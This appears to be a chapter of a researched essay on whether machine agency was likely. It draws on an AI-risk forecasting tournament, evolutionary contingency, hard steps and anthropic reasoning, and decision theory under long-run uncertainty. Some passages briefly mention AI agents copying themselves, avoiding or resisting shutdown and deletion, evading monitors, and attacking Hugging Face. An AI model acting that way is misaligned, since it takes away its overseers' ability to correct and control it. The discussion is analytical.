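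The institute recruited 22 people in two groups of 11. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists. The concerned group were all specialists. The institute found them through the staff of Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and through the effective altruism movement, whose members try to do as much good as possible and often work on AI risk. Over eight weeks the participants read, forecast and argued, online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

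The median sceptic's estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% at the start to 0.12% at the end, while the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants said the arguments they had heard were not the reason their estimates changed. Each group could summarise the other's case well, so simple misunderstanding does not explain the gap.

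Both groups also agreed that by 2100 AI would very likely outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, with medians of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned group. They differed on what would follow. The concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Their risk estimates were much closer when the question covered the next thousand years and included outcomes such as a great fall in population or well-being as well as extinction. The concerned group then gave 40% and the sceptics 30%.

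The institute traced part of the disagreement to different starting points, which amount to different reference classes. The sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often wiped out less intelligent ones. The concerned group also trusted theoretical arguments with several steps more than the sceptics did. One commenter on the institute's summary suggested that the group had to rely on such arguments, since anyone who predicts a break with precedent has to explain why it will happen, while a sceptic can point to the precedent.

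Participants also looked for cruxes, questions due to be settled by 2030 whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute calculated that the answer could be expected to narrow the 22.7-percentage-point gap between the groups by about 1.2 points, or roughly 5%.

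This small figure is compatible with the sceptics being open to persuasion. A rational person's estimate should be the average of the estimates she might hold later, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. If she expected to become less worried, she should be less worried now. A dramatic result could change her estimate a lot, but it adds little to the expected change if she thinks it improbable. The sceptics said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would persuade them more than theory would.

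Another commenter thought it was strong evidence against the concerned group's arguments that the sceptics hadn't changed their minds, since the superforecasters had been selected for accuracy and had little to lose by doing so. This argument deserves some weight, but the superforecasters earned their reputations on short-range questions, mostly about politics and economics, and superforecasters as a group later underestimated progress on AI benchmarks. The participants are also a poor guide to how much experts in general disagree, because the institute chose them because they disagreed.

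They gave their answers more than three years before agents attacked Hugging Face. The attack is closer to a real demonstration than anything the sceptics had seen in 2023, but it does not settle the crux, which was about copying and avoiding shutdown. Asking the same 22 people again would show whether the sceptics change their estimates after such events in the way they said they would.

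## Whether the appearance of new kinds of agents is an accident or to be expected

The history of life is another possible reference class for machine agents. Butler's imaginary observer of the cooling earth was wrong to say that nothing conscious would ever come out of it. His mistake is relevant to machines only if what happened on Earth was likely. If agents arise readily wherever conditions allow, their past appearance is a reason to expect new kinds when conditions change, and the spread of computers may be such a change. If known agents arose by a rare accident, we have much less reason to expect others.

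### Replaying the tape of life

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould made the best-known case for accident in *Wonderful Life* (1989). He imagined replaying the tape of life from the time of the Burgess Shale, a Canadian rock formation that preserves soft-bodied sea animals from about 508 million years ago. Many of those animals left no descendants, and Gould thought that nobody at the time could have picked the survivors. One of them, a small swimmer called *Pikaia*, seemed to be an early relative of the vertebrates. If its kind had died out, there might have been no fish, birds or people. Gould concluded that a replay would almost certainly not produce anything like human intelligence. *Historical Contingency Causes Divergence in Adaptive Expression of the lac Operon* quotes a passage in which he calls contingency "the central principle of all history".

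In 1995, John Beatty argued that every generalisation about living things either follows from mathematics, physics or chemistry, or describes a result of evolution that could have been different. He called this the evolutionary contingency thesis. For example, under Mendel's rule, a parent passes on each of its two copies of a gene half the time. The rule usually holds because of how cells divide to make eggs and sperm, but evolution produced that mechanism and could change it. Some genes already end up in far more than half of an animal's sperm. If Beatty is right, "Intelligence evolves wherever there is enough time" cannot be a law of nature, though it could still be a reliable generalisation, as Mendel's rule is for breeders.

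Simon Conway Morris, a palaeontologist who helped to describe the Burgess Shale fossils, thinks Gould drew the wrong lesson from them. His main evidence is convergence, in which lineages independently evolve similar features. In *Evolution* (2010), he points out that bacteria and archaea, two groups of single-celled organisms, each evolved a rotating motor that drives a whip-like tail. According to National Geographic's *History restricts and guides the evolution of innovations*, a replay of evolution would, on this view, turn out more or less the same, and history would change only the details.

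Gould and Conway Morris partly disagree because they describe outcomes in different amounts of detail. A replay of evolution would almost certainly not produce *Homo sapiens*, but it might still produce an animal that makes tools and plans ahead. Machine agency depends on the broader outcome, so Gould could be right about our species and still tell us little about agents in general. Conway Morris's evidence is limited because a list of convergences leaves out the cases where evolution didn't converge. Feathers seem to have evolved only once, and nobody knows how many useful features never evolved.

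### Which traits evolved more than once

Several abilities related to agency evolved repeatedly. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, compare people with octopuses. Their last common ancestor lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like animal with a very simple nervous system. Yet octopuses have large nervous systems and good memories, and can use tools. Crows, whose ancestors separated from ours about 300 million years ago, use tools too. Without training, a crow called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook and used it to lift a bucket of food out of a tube.

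| Trait | Known independent origins | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Eyes that form images | Perhaps 40 | They rely on related proteins from a common ancestor |
| Complex learning and tool use | Several, including apes, elephants, crows and octopuses | The common ancestor already had neurons |
| Large, complex nervous systems | At least two, in vertebrates and octopuses | Some designs may not extend to human-level intelligence |
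| Neurons | One, or possibly two | Biologists dispute whether comb jellies evolved theirs separately |
| Cells with a nucleus | One among living things | Other origins may have left no survivors |
| Technological civilisation | One | The first may have prevented others |

The traits at the bottom of the table look like accidents, but a trait can appear unique for other reasons. In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) discuss the possibility that other lineages evolved the same trait and died out. If an innovation arose ten times and each new lineage had a 90% chance of extinction, the chance that at least one lineage would survive is about 65%, and the chance that exactly one would survive is about 39%. So if any lineage survives, there is about a 60% chance that it is the only one and that an innovation that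 arose ten times will look like a fluke.

The ancestor of algae and land plants acquired its chloroplasts more than a billion years ago by taking in a photosynthetic bacterium. Biologists long thought this event was unique, until they realised that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had taken in a different photosynthetic bacterium only 90 to 140 million years ago. They know of just three photosynthetic *Paulinella* species. If these had lived and died out in the distant past, palaeontologists would almost certainly not have recognised them as a second case.

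The first lineage can also prevent a second by taking over resources or changing the environment. Early photosynthetic organisms, for instance, filled the air with oxygen and destroyed the conditions in which life had begun. Humans may have driven their closest rivals, the Neanderthals, to extinction, although researchers disagree about this. A single technological civilisation is therefore weak evidence that such civilisations are hard to evolve. It isn't evidence that they are easy to evolve either, because we would also see only one if it were a fluke.

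### The citrate experiment

Biologists can replay the history of bacteria, though not that of a planet. In 1988 Richard Lenski started twelve populations of *Escherichia coli* from a single ancestor. Every day since, researchers have moved a small part of each population into fresh liquid that contains a little glucose. They also freeze samples every 500 generations and can revive them later. Blount (2018), in *Contingency and determinism in evolution*, calls this design a parallel replay, because identical populations evolve under the same conditions.

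The liquid contains about twelve molecules of citrate for every molecule of glucose, a leftover from a 1950 recipe. *E. coli* normally cannot feed on citrate when oxygen is present, so the bacteria had a large supply of food they could not use. For more than 30,000 generations, no population evolved the ability to use it. Then a weak citrate user appeared in one population, and by generation 33,000 its descendants used citrate well enough to make the population several times larger.

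Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008), in *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, investigated why the bacteria had taken so long to evolve the ability to use citrate. The bacteria might have needed one extremely rare mutation, which could have happened at any time, or an ordinary mutation that worked only in bacteria that already had certain others. The researchers revived samples from different dates and let them evolve again. If one rare mutation were enough, early samples would be as likely as late ones to produce citrate users.

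The researchers ran three sets of replays, in which 4 of 72, 5 of 340 and 8 of 2,800 cultures produced citrate users. All 17 of these cultures came from samples taken at generation 20,000 or later. The researchers found no citrate users among 8.4 trillion cells of the original ancestor, or among 9 trillion cells descended from samples of the first 15,000 generations. They concluded that some earlier change in this population had made citrate use more likely to evolve.

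In *Rapid Evolution of Citrate Utilization by Escherichia coli by Direct Selection*, Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich (2016) replied that the innovation was rare only because of how Lenski had set up his experiment. They grew *E. coli* for at least a week at a time in liquid where citrate was the only food, or where the other food soon ran out, and obtained 46 independent citrate users. The first mutations took as few as 12 generations, and improvements followed within 100. The mutations were of the same kind as those in Lenski's population.

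In *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (2018), Leon, D'Alton and colleagues explained how both results could be right. They inserted the first citrate mutation into the original ancestor and into strains from different dates, then measured how well the altered bacteria competed. In the ancestor, the mutation gave an advantage of about 1%, close to the smallest difference they could measure. It was harmful in 11 of 23 later strains, and in five of those it reduced fitness by more than 20%. In the lineage that eventually succeeded, it had become beneficial again by generation 29,000, with an advantage of about 2.4%.

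An advantage of 1% was not enough at the start, because other mutations improved growth on glucose by much more. Bacteria with those mutations would have driven out any weak citrate users before the weak users acquired a second mutation that let them use citrate well. By generation 29,000 most of the large improvements had happened, so weak citrate users could survive longer. Starvation removes this competition, because when citrate is the only food, a cell that uses it badly still does better than a cell that cannot grow.

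Two of the challengers, Minnich and Hovde (2025), were not persuaded. In *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, they attribute the long wait to the strain Lenski chose. It has a broken gene, so it needs an additional mutation to recover a nutrient it loses while taking in citrate. They think all twelve populations would probably have changed quickly if he had used another common strain. They also estimate the combined chance of the two mutations at about one in 10<sup>14</sup>, and say about 10<sup>14</sup> cells had lived by the time the innovation appeared. They conclude that the long wait needs no special explanation.

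This calculation assumes that the two mutations must happen in the same cell, but the second can happen in a descendant many generations later. Minnich and Hovde estimate that the first happens in about one cell in 100,000. Each of Lenski's populations grows to several hundred million cells a day, so every population should have produced thousands of weak citrate users daily. If their estimate is right, Leon and colleagues' measurements explain why none of these lasted. Minnich and Hovde's point about the strain is a good one, but it is evidence that history matters, since the gene broke before the experiment began.

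Some evidence from the same experiment supports Conway Morris. All twelve populations became fitter at similar rates, which slowed over time, and all acquired mutations in a gene called *nadR*. An ability seems likely to evolve repeatedly when every step towards it brings a large enough benefit, but if an early step brings little or no benefit, whether the ability evolves can depend on what else has happened to the population.

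### Hard steps

The physicist Brandon Carter proposed in 1983 that the evolution of intelligent life depended on one or two steps far less likely than the use of citrate. He noticed that intelligence appeared rather late in the time available. By current estimates, it took about 4.6 billion years, and the warming sun will make Earth uninhabitable in roughly another billion.

Carter considered how long evolution would need, on average, to produce intelligent observers. If the average were a small fraction of a planet's habitable life, he would expect us to find ourselves on a much younger Earth. It would be a strange coincidence if the average were close to the lifetime of the sun, since mutations have nothing to do with how stars burn. He therefore thought the average must be far longer than the time available. In that case intelligent life almost never appears, and when it does, it must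 appear before its planet becomes uninhabitable, probably late in that period. He called the obstacles hard steps, which his *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) defines as steps that are unlikely to happen in the time available.

This model makes a prediction about dates. If a hard step has the same tiny chance of happening in every million years, then on a planet where it does happen, it is about as likely to happen early as late. On planets where *n* such steps all occur in order within a time *T*, their dates are therefore spread like *n* points placed at random on a line of length *T*. The points divide the line into *n* + 1 pieces, and the average length of each piece is

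*T* / (*n* + 1).

Popular candidates for hard steps are the origin of life, photosynthesis that produces oxygen, cells with a nucleus, animals, and humans. With five steps in 5.6 billion years, the expected gap is 5.6/6, or about 0.93 billion years. Mills and colleagues calculate that the actual gaps between the candidates average 0.84 billion years, and about a billion years remain after the last one, so the model seems to fit well.

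The fit is less impressive than it looks. The formula gives an average over many planets, and on any one planet, random points would usually be unevenly spaced. With five steps, the standard deviation of each gap is about 0.8 billion years, but the actual gaps vary by only 0.2 to 0.4 billion years, so Earth's history is more regular than we would expect from the model. People also chose the candidate steps knowing roughly when they had happened, and they disagree on the list. Carter began with one or two hard steps, while the physicists John Barrow and Frank Tipler listed ten.

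The spacing also cannot show how hard the steps were. Shulman and Bostrom quote an example from the economist Robin Hanson, in which someone has an hour to pick five locks by trial and error. Three of the locks would normally take 1, 10 and 100 hours. In the rare cases where the person opens all five in time, these three take about the same time each, on average. This would stay roughly true even if one of them normally took a million years.

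The model limits how many hard steps there could have been. The chance that all *n* random dates fall within the first 4.6 of 5.6 billion years is (4.6/5.6)<sup>*n*</sup>, which is 37% for five steps and 2% for twenty. If intelligence had needed twenty hard steps, we would expect to have arrived much closer to the end of that period.

Mills and colleagues explain our late arrival differently. They think there may have been no hard steps, and that each innovation could not occur until Earth's environment allowed it. People can live permanently only where the air has more than about half of today's sea-level oxygen. The atmosphere has reliably contained that much for only about the last 400 million years, or 9% of Earth's history. Open fires, on which industry depends, need nearly 90% of today's level.

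This is a serious alternative, but Mills and colleagues do not claim to have refuted Carter. They still have to explain why oxygen took most of the planet's habitable life to build up. If that delay was normal, intelligence might be common on old planets, but if Earth was lucky that oxygen built up in time, the build-up was itself a hard step, as they acknowledge. As a test, they suggest using telescopes to look for oxygen-rich air on older Earth-like planets. If many have it, neither photosynthesis nor the build-up of oxygen was very hard. The later steps from cells to civilisation would remain untested unless astronomers also found signs of technology.

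### What observers can infer from their own existence

Anyone who studies the origin of intelligence lives on a planet where intelligence arose. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate this selection effect with two hypotheses, that intelligence evolves on most planets that have life and that it evolves on only one in 10<sup>1000</sup> of them. Under either hypothesis, every civilisation will find that evolution produced it. Because both hypotheses make this observation certain, its likelihood ratio is 1 by Sober's rule for weighing evidence, and it favours neither.

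The philosopher David Chalmers and the roboticist Hans Moravec argue that because blind evolution produced human intelligence, human engineers can probably produce it too, and before long. This is more ambitious than the existence-proof argument, whose conclusion is only that physics allows such intelligence. Their argument assumes that intelligence was not extremely hard for evolution to produce, and our own existence may not support that assumption.

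Philosophers disagree about how observers should reason here. According to the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were a random member of a class of observers, such as all human beings. Under the self-indication assumption, your existence is also evidence for hypotheses with more observers like you. Shulman and Bostrom compare the two assumptions using an imaginary coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people in numbered rooms, and if it lands tails, a thousand. You are one of these people, and you learn that your room number is between 1 and 10.

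With self-sampling alone, you start at even odds. A low room number is certain under heads but has only a 1% chance under tails, so seeing one should make you think heads is 100 times as likely as tails. If you add self-indication, your existence already makes tails 100 times as likely as heads, because tails creates 100 times as many people. Seeing the low room number cancels this out, and you end at even odds.

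Self-indication multiplies the odds of easy evolution over hard evolution by about 10<sup>1000</sup>, because easy evolution produces that many times more observers like us. Shulman and Bostrom note that this would outweigh contrary evidence of a trillion trillion to one. It is hard to believe that anyone could learn so much about biology merely from existing. The principle also has the strange result that anyone who gave the slightest chance to an infinite world with infinitely many observers like us would have to be certain that we live in it.

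Under self-sampling alone, our existence does not show that intelligence was easy to evolve, but facts that our existence did not require can still be evidence. People could have evolved without octopuses or crows, so the fact that these animals also became clever is evidence that evolution did not need extraordinary luck to get from simple nervous systems to quite sophisticated ones. Shulman and Bostrom admit that evolution may have needed such luck before the common ancestor of these animals and humans, perhaps to produce neurons, or later, to get from a crow's abilities to a human's.

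Hard steps probably do not explain most of what makes a human brain different from a chimpanzee's. The last hard step could be recent, because observers would appear soon after it. But if there were five hard steps, the other four would be spread at random over the previous 4.6 billion years. The chance that any of those four fell within the 6 million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees is about 4 × 6/4,600, or 0.5%.

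Shulman and Bostrom conclude that self-indication strongly supports the assumption that intelligence was not extremely hard to evolve, while self-sampling gives it perhaps moderate support. The conclusion from self-sampling is safer to rely on because it depends on facts about animals and dates that biologists can check.

### What carries over to machines

Intelligence might be hard to engineer even if it evolved without extraordinary luck. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that repeating the process on computers, by simulating a billion years of animal nervous systems within one year, would take between 10<sup>31</sup> and 10<sup>44</sup> operations a second. The fastest supercomputer of the time managed 10<sup>16</sup>, and a century of progress at the usual rate would not have closed the gap. Selecting only for intelligence could greatly reduce the computation needed, since natural selection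 also favors traits such as resistance to parasites, but they could not say whether the reduction would be a factor of 10<sup>5</sup> or 10<sup>25</sup>.

Developers built today's AI agents from language models trained on text that people had written, so the models began with the products of an existing intelligence. This makes the rarity of intelligence in the universe much less relevant to how likely machine agents are. Even if human minds were a one in 10<sup>1000</sup> accident, that accident has already happened, and engineers do not need another. Machine agents could therefore be likely on Earth even if Carter is right about life on other planets.

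Engineers also choose what to reward. Companies want software that completes long tasks without help, and they train and select their models for it, much as Van Hofwegen and colleagues selected bacteria that could live on citrate. Companies can also copy successful models exactly and use an idea from one design in another, whereas genes rarely pass between animal species. Under these conditions, we would expect machines to acquire agency in the minimal sense, and they have already done so.

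The stronger kind of agency that Barandiaran and Jaeger describe is different, because few companies are trying to make machines that maintain themselves for their own sake. Biology offers less guidance here because organisms all evolved under pressure to survive and reproduce, whereas developers can delete a model that does its job badly and may also delete one that resists deletion. Self-maintaining machines might still appear as a by-product of something people do reward, as citrate use did in flasks of glucose. But the citrate experiment gives no reason to expect this soon, since citrate use evolved in only one of twelve populations in more than 60,000 generations.

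### Simultaneous invention

Technology also converges. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. Newton and Leibniz both developed calculus, for example, and Darwin and Wallace both thought of natural selection. Ogburn and Thomas asked whether inventions are inevitable, and argued that they depend largely on existing knowledge. For instance, once people had steam engines and boats, somebody was likely to build a steamboat.

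The sociologist Robert Merton and Elinor Barber studied 264 multiple discoveries, of which 179 involved two discoverers and the rest three or more. In 1961, Merton argued that multiple discovery is the normal pattern in science, even where the record shows only one discoverer. Scientists often abandon a project when they learn that someone else has finished it, so many second discoveries never happen. Similarly, the first lineage to fill a niche may prevent a second from filling it.

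These lists do not show that any particular invention was inevitable. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price explained why in 1963 by imagining 1,000 blindfolded men who each reach at random for one of 1,000 apples. On average, about 264 apples have two or more men reaching for them, 368 have one, and 368 have none. A researcher who studied only the picked apples would see many multiple discoveries, although each apple had more than a one in three chance of being missed. If inventors work like this, the number of multiple discoveries is evidence that many people were searching, but not that they would find everything within reach.

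AI agents are a poor example of independent invention. Several companies sell similar agents, but these companies read the same papers, hire each other's staff and buy much of the same hardware. Their success shows that the method is repeatable, but not that people would have found it by several separate routes.

### The hardware lottery

The computer scientist Sara Hooker gives a reason to think that researchers might have found a different approach, or found the current one much later. In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), she argues that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it is no better than its rivals. Her main example is the neural network. Several people independently worked out backpropagation, the standard way to train such networks, between the 1960s and the 1980s, but large networks were impractical for decades because ordinary processors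 do most of their work one step at a time.

Companies developed graphics processors mainly for video games, but the processors do many simple calculations at once, which happens to be what neural networks need. Hooker describes how Google researchers in 2012 used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later, another team did the same task with only two ordinary processor cores and four graphics processors.

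The method also depended for some years on a small group of people. Neural networks were unfashionable in the early 2000s, and a Canadian research institute funded a programme under Geoffrey Hinton that helped a few researchers keep working on them. Without gamers and this programme, there might be no AI agents in 2026, but it is much less plausible that there would be none all century. Backpropagation was already in print, and scientists who simulate weather or molecules also wanted chips that do many calculations at once. A different history of hardware would probably have changed when machine agents appeared, and perhaps how they worked, more than whether anyone ever built them.

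## Reasoning about long-run outcomes that depend on earlier events and choices

The role of chance is easier to judge in the past than in the future, because people already know which past ideas worked. Anyone predicting the future has to allow for discoveries that nobody has made yet, and the philosopher Karl Popper thought this made it impossible to predict history.

### Popper's argument about knowledge

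In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), Popper argued against historicism, his name for the belief that people can predict the course of history scientifically. His premises were that the growth of human knowledge strongly influences history and that no rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow. He concluded that nobody can predict the future course of history.

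An article on Mises Wire calls the premise about predicting knowledge the key step. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre illustrated it with someone in the Stone Age who predicts the invention of the wheel. When asked what a wheel is, the person describes a rim, spokes and an axle, and by doing so invents it. Popper himself argued that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a calculating machine, can use scientific methods to predict its own future results. A teacher can predict what a pupil will find in a classroom experiment because the teacher already knows the answer, but nobody already knows what humanity will discover.

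The premise is convincing about the content of discoveries but much less so about their timing, rate and limits. The leaders of the Human Genome Project planned in 1990 to finish within 15 years and finished in 13, although nobody could have written down the sequence in advance. Davidson could estimate that mathematicians solve about one in 170 famous conjectures a year without knowing any of the proofs. An engineer can be confident that no discovery will lead to a perpetual motion machine, if present physics is right on that point. In 1950 nobody could have explained how a language model works without inventing one, but Turing could estimate how much storage a convincing machine would need.

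Popper's conclusion is also broader than his premises. Knowledge can strongly influence history without influencing every part of it. Demographers can estimate how many people will be 60 in 2060, because those people are already alive. Popper accepted conditional predictions, which state what will happen if certain conditions hold. His argument therefore counts against claims to know how future machine agents will work, but not against claims about how soon some kind of agent might arrive or what would follow if one did.

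Popper also doubted that people could find a law of history by watching a single history. In a passage quoted by the blog Farnam Street, he said that someone who had only ever observed one caterpillar could not foresee the butterfly. He warned that a trend is not a law, because it depends on conditions that may change. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to about two thousand years of population estimates, and the curve reached infinity on 13 November 2026. Population growth began to slow within about a decade of their article, and the population in 2026 was a little over eight billion.

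### An urn in which early events matter most

A model published in 1923 by the mathematicians Florian Eggenberger and George Pólya shows how an outcome can be partly predictable and partly open, though Popper's argument can make it seem that it must be wholly one or the other. An urn holds one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back, adds another ball of the same colour, and repeats this indefinitely.

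The share of red balls jumps around at first and then settles. Mathematicians can prove that it will settle with probability 1, but before the first draw, every final share between 0 and 1 is equally likely.

Suppose the urn holds *r* red balls and *b* blue ones. The expected share of red after the next draw is

[*r*/(*r* + *b*)] × [(*r* + 1)/(*r* + *b* + 1)] + [*b*/(*r* + *b*)] × [*r*/(*r* + *b* + 1)] = *r*/(*r* + *b*).

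This equals the present share, and the same is true at every later draw, so the expected final share is also *r*/(*r* + *b*). With one ball of each colour, it is 1/2. One extra red ball at the start raises it to 2/3 and raises the chance that red ends up in the majority from 50% to 75%. If someone adds the extra red ball when the urn already holds fifty of each colour, the expected share rises only to 51/101, or about 0.505, and the chance of a red majority to about 54%.

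A person who wants to influence the final share of colours in the urn should therefore act early, when the outcome is hardest to predict. Once the urn holds fifty balls of each colour, the final share of either colour has about a 95% chance of lying between 0.4 and 0.6, so forecasting is easier but adding one ball makes little difference.

The urn also shows how little a single history can reveal about contingency. Draws from the urn have the same statistical pattern as tosses of a coin whose chance of heads was picked uniformly at random between 0 and 1 before the first toss. An observer who sees 70% red therefore cannot tell whether early luck produced that share or it was fixed from the start. To find out, the observer would have to add a ball or start again from the same point, as Lenski's team did with frozen bacteria, and nobody can run such a test on the history of technology.

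### Lock-in and the QWERTY keyboard

In the 1980s the economist W. Brian Arthur used models of this kind to study competing technologies. Many technologies become more useful as more people adopt them, and in some of Arthur's models one technology ends up with the whole market.

Suppose half of all buyers prefer technology A by 10 units of value, half prefer B by 10, and each earlier sale of a technology adds 1 unit to its value. Buyers arrive in random order and at first choose the one they prefer. Once either technology leads by 11 sales, its popularity outweighs any preference for the other, so everyone buys it from then on. One of the two is certain to lock in this way, after 121 sales on average, but each has an even chance at the start.

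The economic historian Paul David argued in 1985 that the QWERTY keyboard became standard because typists learned the layout most offices had, and offices bought the machines typists already knew how to use. Almost nobody switched to the alternative August Dvorak patented in 1936, even though David cited US Navy experiments in which the faster typing repaid the cost of retraining within ten days of full-time work.

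Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, also economists, disputed this in 1990. They found serious faults in the Navy study and suspected that Dvorak had been involved in it. They preferred a 1956 study for the US government, which found no advantage in retraining typists. In their view, QWERTY survived because no rival was enough of an improvement to justify the cost of switching.

Their criticism is strong, but it is mainly about whether the market chose badly. Early events could still have decided which of two equally good keyboards won. Similarly, the AI agent designs that companies adopt first may be hard to replace whether or not they are the best. The fact that a design has lasted does not show that it was inevitable or that a better one was available.

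### Significance, persistence and contingency

Someone deciding what to work on needs to know how much difference an early choice will make. MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, divide this into three quantities. Take some feature of the world, such as a law, and an event that affects it. Let *T* be how long the feature lasts if the event happens, Δ*T* the part of that time that is due to the event, and Δ*V* the value that the event adds. Then

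significance = Δ*V*/Δ*T*, persistence = *T*, contingency = Δ*T*/*T*,

and the product of the three is Δ*V*. Contingency here measures how far the feature depends on one event.

Suppose one campaign about AI agents wins a rule worth 10 units of value a year that will last 100 years, but governments would have adopted the same rule five years later anyway. Its contingency is 5/100, so the campaign adds 10 × 100 × 0.05 = 50 units. Another campaign wins a narrower rule worth 3 units a year that lasts 40 years and that nobody else would have proposed. Its contingency is 1, so the campaign adds 3 × 40 × 1 = 120 units. Looking only at value and duration would make the first campaign seem about eight times as good.

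MacAskill and his co-authors also give an example in which a feature's value grows, from 1 unit to 2, 4 and 8 over four successive periods. The feature would have existed in the middle two periods anyway, and the event adds the first and last. Significance is 9/2, persistence is 4 and contingency is 1/2, and multiplying them gives 9 units. They also offer an alternative definition of contingency, as the share of the feature's total value that is due to the event. That share is 9/15, or 0.6, so people who agree on all the facts can still report different figures for contingency, depending on the definition they use.

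Uncertainty makes it easy to misuse the formula. Suppose a rule worth 1 unit a year is equally likely to last 100 years and depend entirely on the campaign, or to last 10 years and not depend on it at all. The campaign adds 50 units on average. Multiplying the average duration of 55 years by the average contingency of 0.5 gives 27.5, which is too low because the rule lasts longer when it depends on the campaign. MacAskill and colleagues avoid this mistake by calculating contingency as the expected extra time, 50 years, divided by the expected total, 55 years.

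The hardest thing to estimate is what would have happened otherwise. As in the urn example, watching events unfold does not reveal it.

### Whether the effects wash out

Some systems, unlike the urn, soon lose any trace of a push, as a marble in a bowl does when it settles back to the bottom. If history is like that, attempts to improve the distant future will achieve little. Christian Tarsney examines this objection to longtermism, the view that what we ought to do depends mainly on effects in the far future, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*. He notes that forecasts become less accurate at longer range, and that there is no collection of forecasts for more than a century ahead with which to measure the decline.

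Tarsney compares two ways to spend $1 million. Spent on public health, the money buys about 10,000 years of healthy life, which he treats as one unit of value. The alternative is to spend it on reducing the risk that humanity dies out within the next thousand years. He assumes, very cautiously, that spending the money this way raises the chance of survival by 2 × 10<sup>−14</sup>.

Later events can cancel the benefit. Humanity might survive the next thousand years and then die out, or it might die out and another civilisation might take its place. After either event, it no longer matters whether the money worked. If such events happen at a yearly rate *r*, the chance that the benefit still exists after *t* years is e<sup>−*rt*</sup>. Half the expected effect is gone after about 69 years at a rate of 1% a year, or after about 6,900 years at 0.01%.

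If people stay on Earth and life goes on producing value at roughly today's rate, survival is worth 600,000 units a year. The expected value of the money is then approximately

2 × 10<sup>−14</sup> × 600,000 / *r* = 0.000000012 / *r*.

This exceeds the one unit from public health only if *r* is below 0.000000012, or about one disrupting event in 83 million years. If people instead spread through the galaxy and beyond, the value at stake grows as they reach more stars, and the threshold rises to about 0.000135, or one event in 7,400 years. Even without space travel, the threshold is 0.006 under the more optimistic assumptions that the money raises the chance of survival by one in ten billion and civilisation becomes a hundred times as valuable.

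Nobody knows the true rate, and using an average rate would understate how much of the effect we should expect to last. Suppose *r* is equally likely to be 1% or 0.01%. After a thousand years, the expected share of the effect that remains is about 45%, nearly all of it from the case where the rate is low. The average rate of about 0.5% would leave less than 1%. Tarsney finds that even small probabilities of a low *r* and of space settlement favour reducing the risk of extinction. His reply to the objection therefore works under his assumptions, but it may depend on very unlikely cases.

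The reply is weaker for most other attempts to shape the future. Tarsney suspects that *r* is higher for institutions and values than for extinction, because later generations can more easily undo a reform or achieve it themselves. The next legislature could repeal a law about machine agents passed in 2026, while extinction is very hard to reverse.

### Whether anyone can tell good effects from bad

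Tarsney's calculation assumes that the money makes survival more likely. In *Cluelessness*, Hilary Greaves asks whether people can know even the direction of their actions' long-run effects.

She begins with someone who helps an old lady across the road. This slightly delays both of them and everyone they meet. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a delay of seconds changes which child they have. Everything that child and its descendants do then follows partly from the walk across the road. These effects don't fade over time or cancel out. If an act has 10,000 independent effects, each equally likely to add or subtract one unit, the total will typically be around 100 units above or below zero.

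Greaves thinks this case is harmless, because we have no more reason to expect good distant effects from helping than from not helping. The unknown effects may be huge, but they add nothing to the difference in expected value. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, a later discussion note, argues that her distinction between such simple cases and harder ones fails.

In the harder cases, there are arguments on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves's example is a charity that gives out nets to prevent malaria. Saving children's lives also changes the size of the population for generations, and there are serious reasons to think this is good and to think it is bad. A researcher who finds a way to catch AI agents evading their monitors faces a similar problem. Publishing the method might help companies contain their agents, or it might give them the confidence to release more dangerous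 ones.

Greaves explores the idea that people in this position should not settle on a single probability. Suppose an act has a direct benefit of 1 unit and a long-run effect of either 10 units of good or 10 of harm. If the evidence allows any probability of good between 30% and 70%, the act's expected value ranges from −3 to +5. One rule she considers permits an act unless some alternative is better at every probability in the range. This rule is coherent, but it permits both acting and refraining here, so it doesn't help anyone choose between them.

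### Outcomes nobody has thought of

In Greaves's cases, people can at least name the effects that worry them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) acknowledges that its list of future developments leaves out technologies nobody has imagined, and that these might be most of them. Standard decision theory does not allow for such gaps. It starts from a list of possible states of the world and assumes that the decision maker considers nothing outside it, as *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) explains.

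One response is to put a value on the unknown. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) models a person who admits that her beliefs may be incomplete. If she gives a weight ξ to outcomes she has not thought of and assigns them the value *v*\*, she values an action at

ξ*v*\* + (1 − ξ) × (the expected value of the outcomes she knows about).

The weight on the unknown can differ between actions. Suppose a bold policy has a known expected value of 10 and a weight of 0.2 on the unknown, while a cautious one has a known value of 4 and a weight of 0.05. The bold policy has the higher overall value if *v*\* is 0 (8 versus 3.8), but the cautious one does if *v*\* is −30 (2.3 versus 2). The formula shows how the disagreement depends on *v*\*, but it doesn't determine what *v*\* should be.

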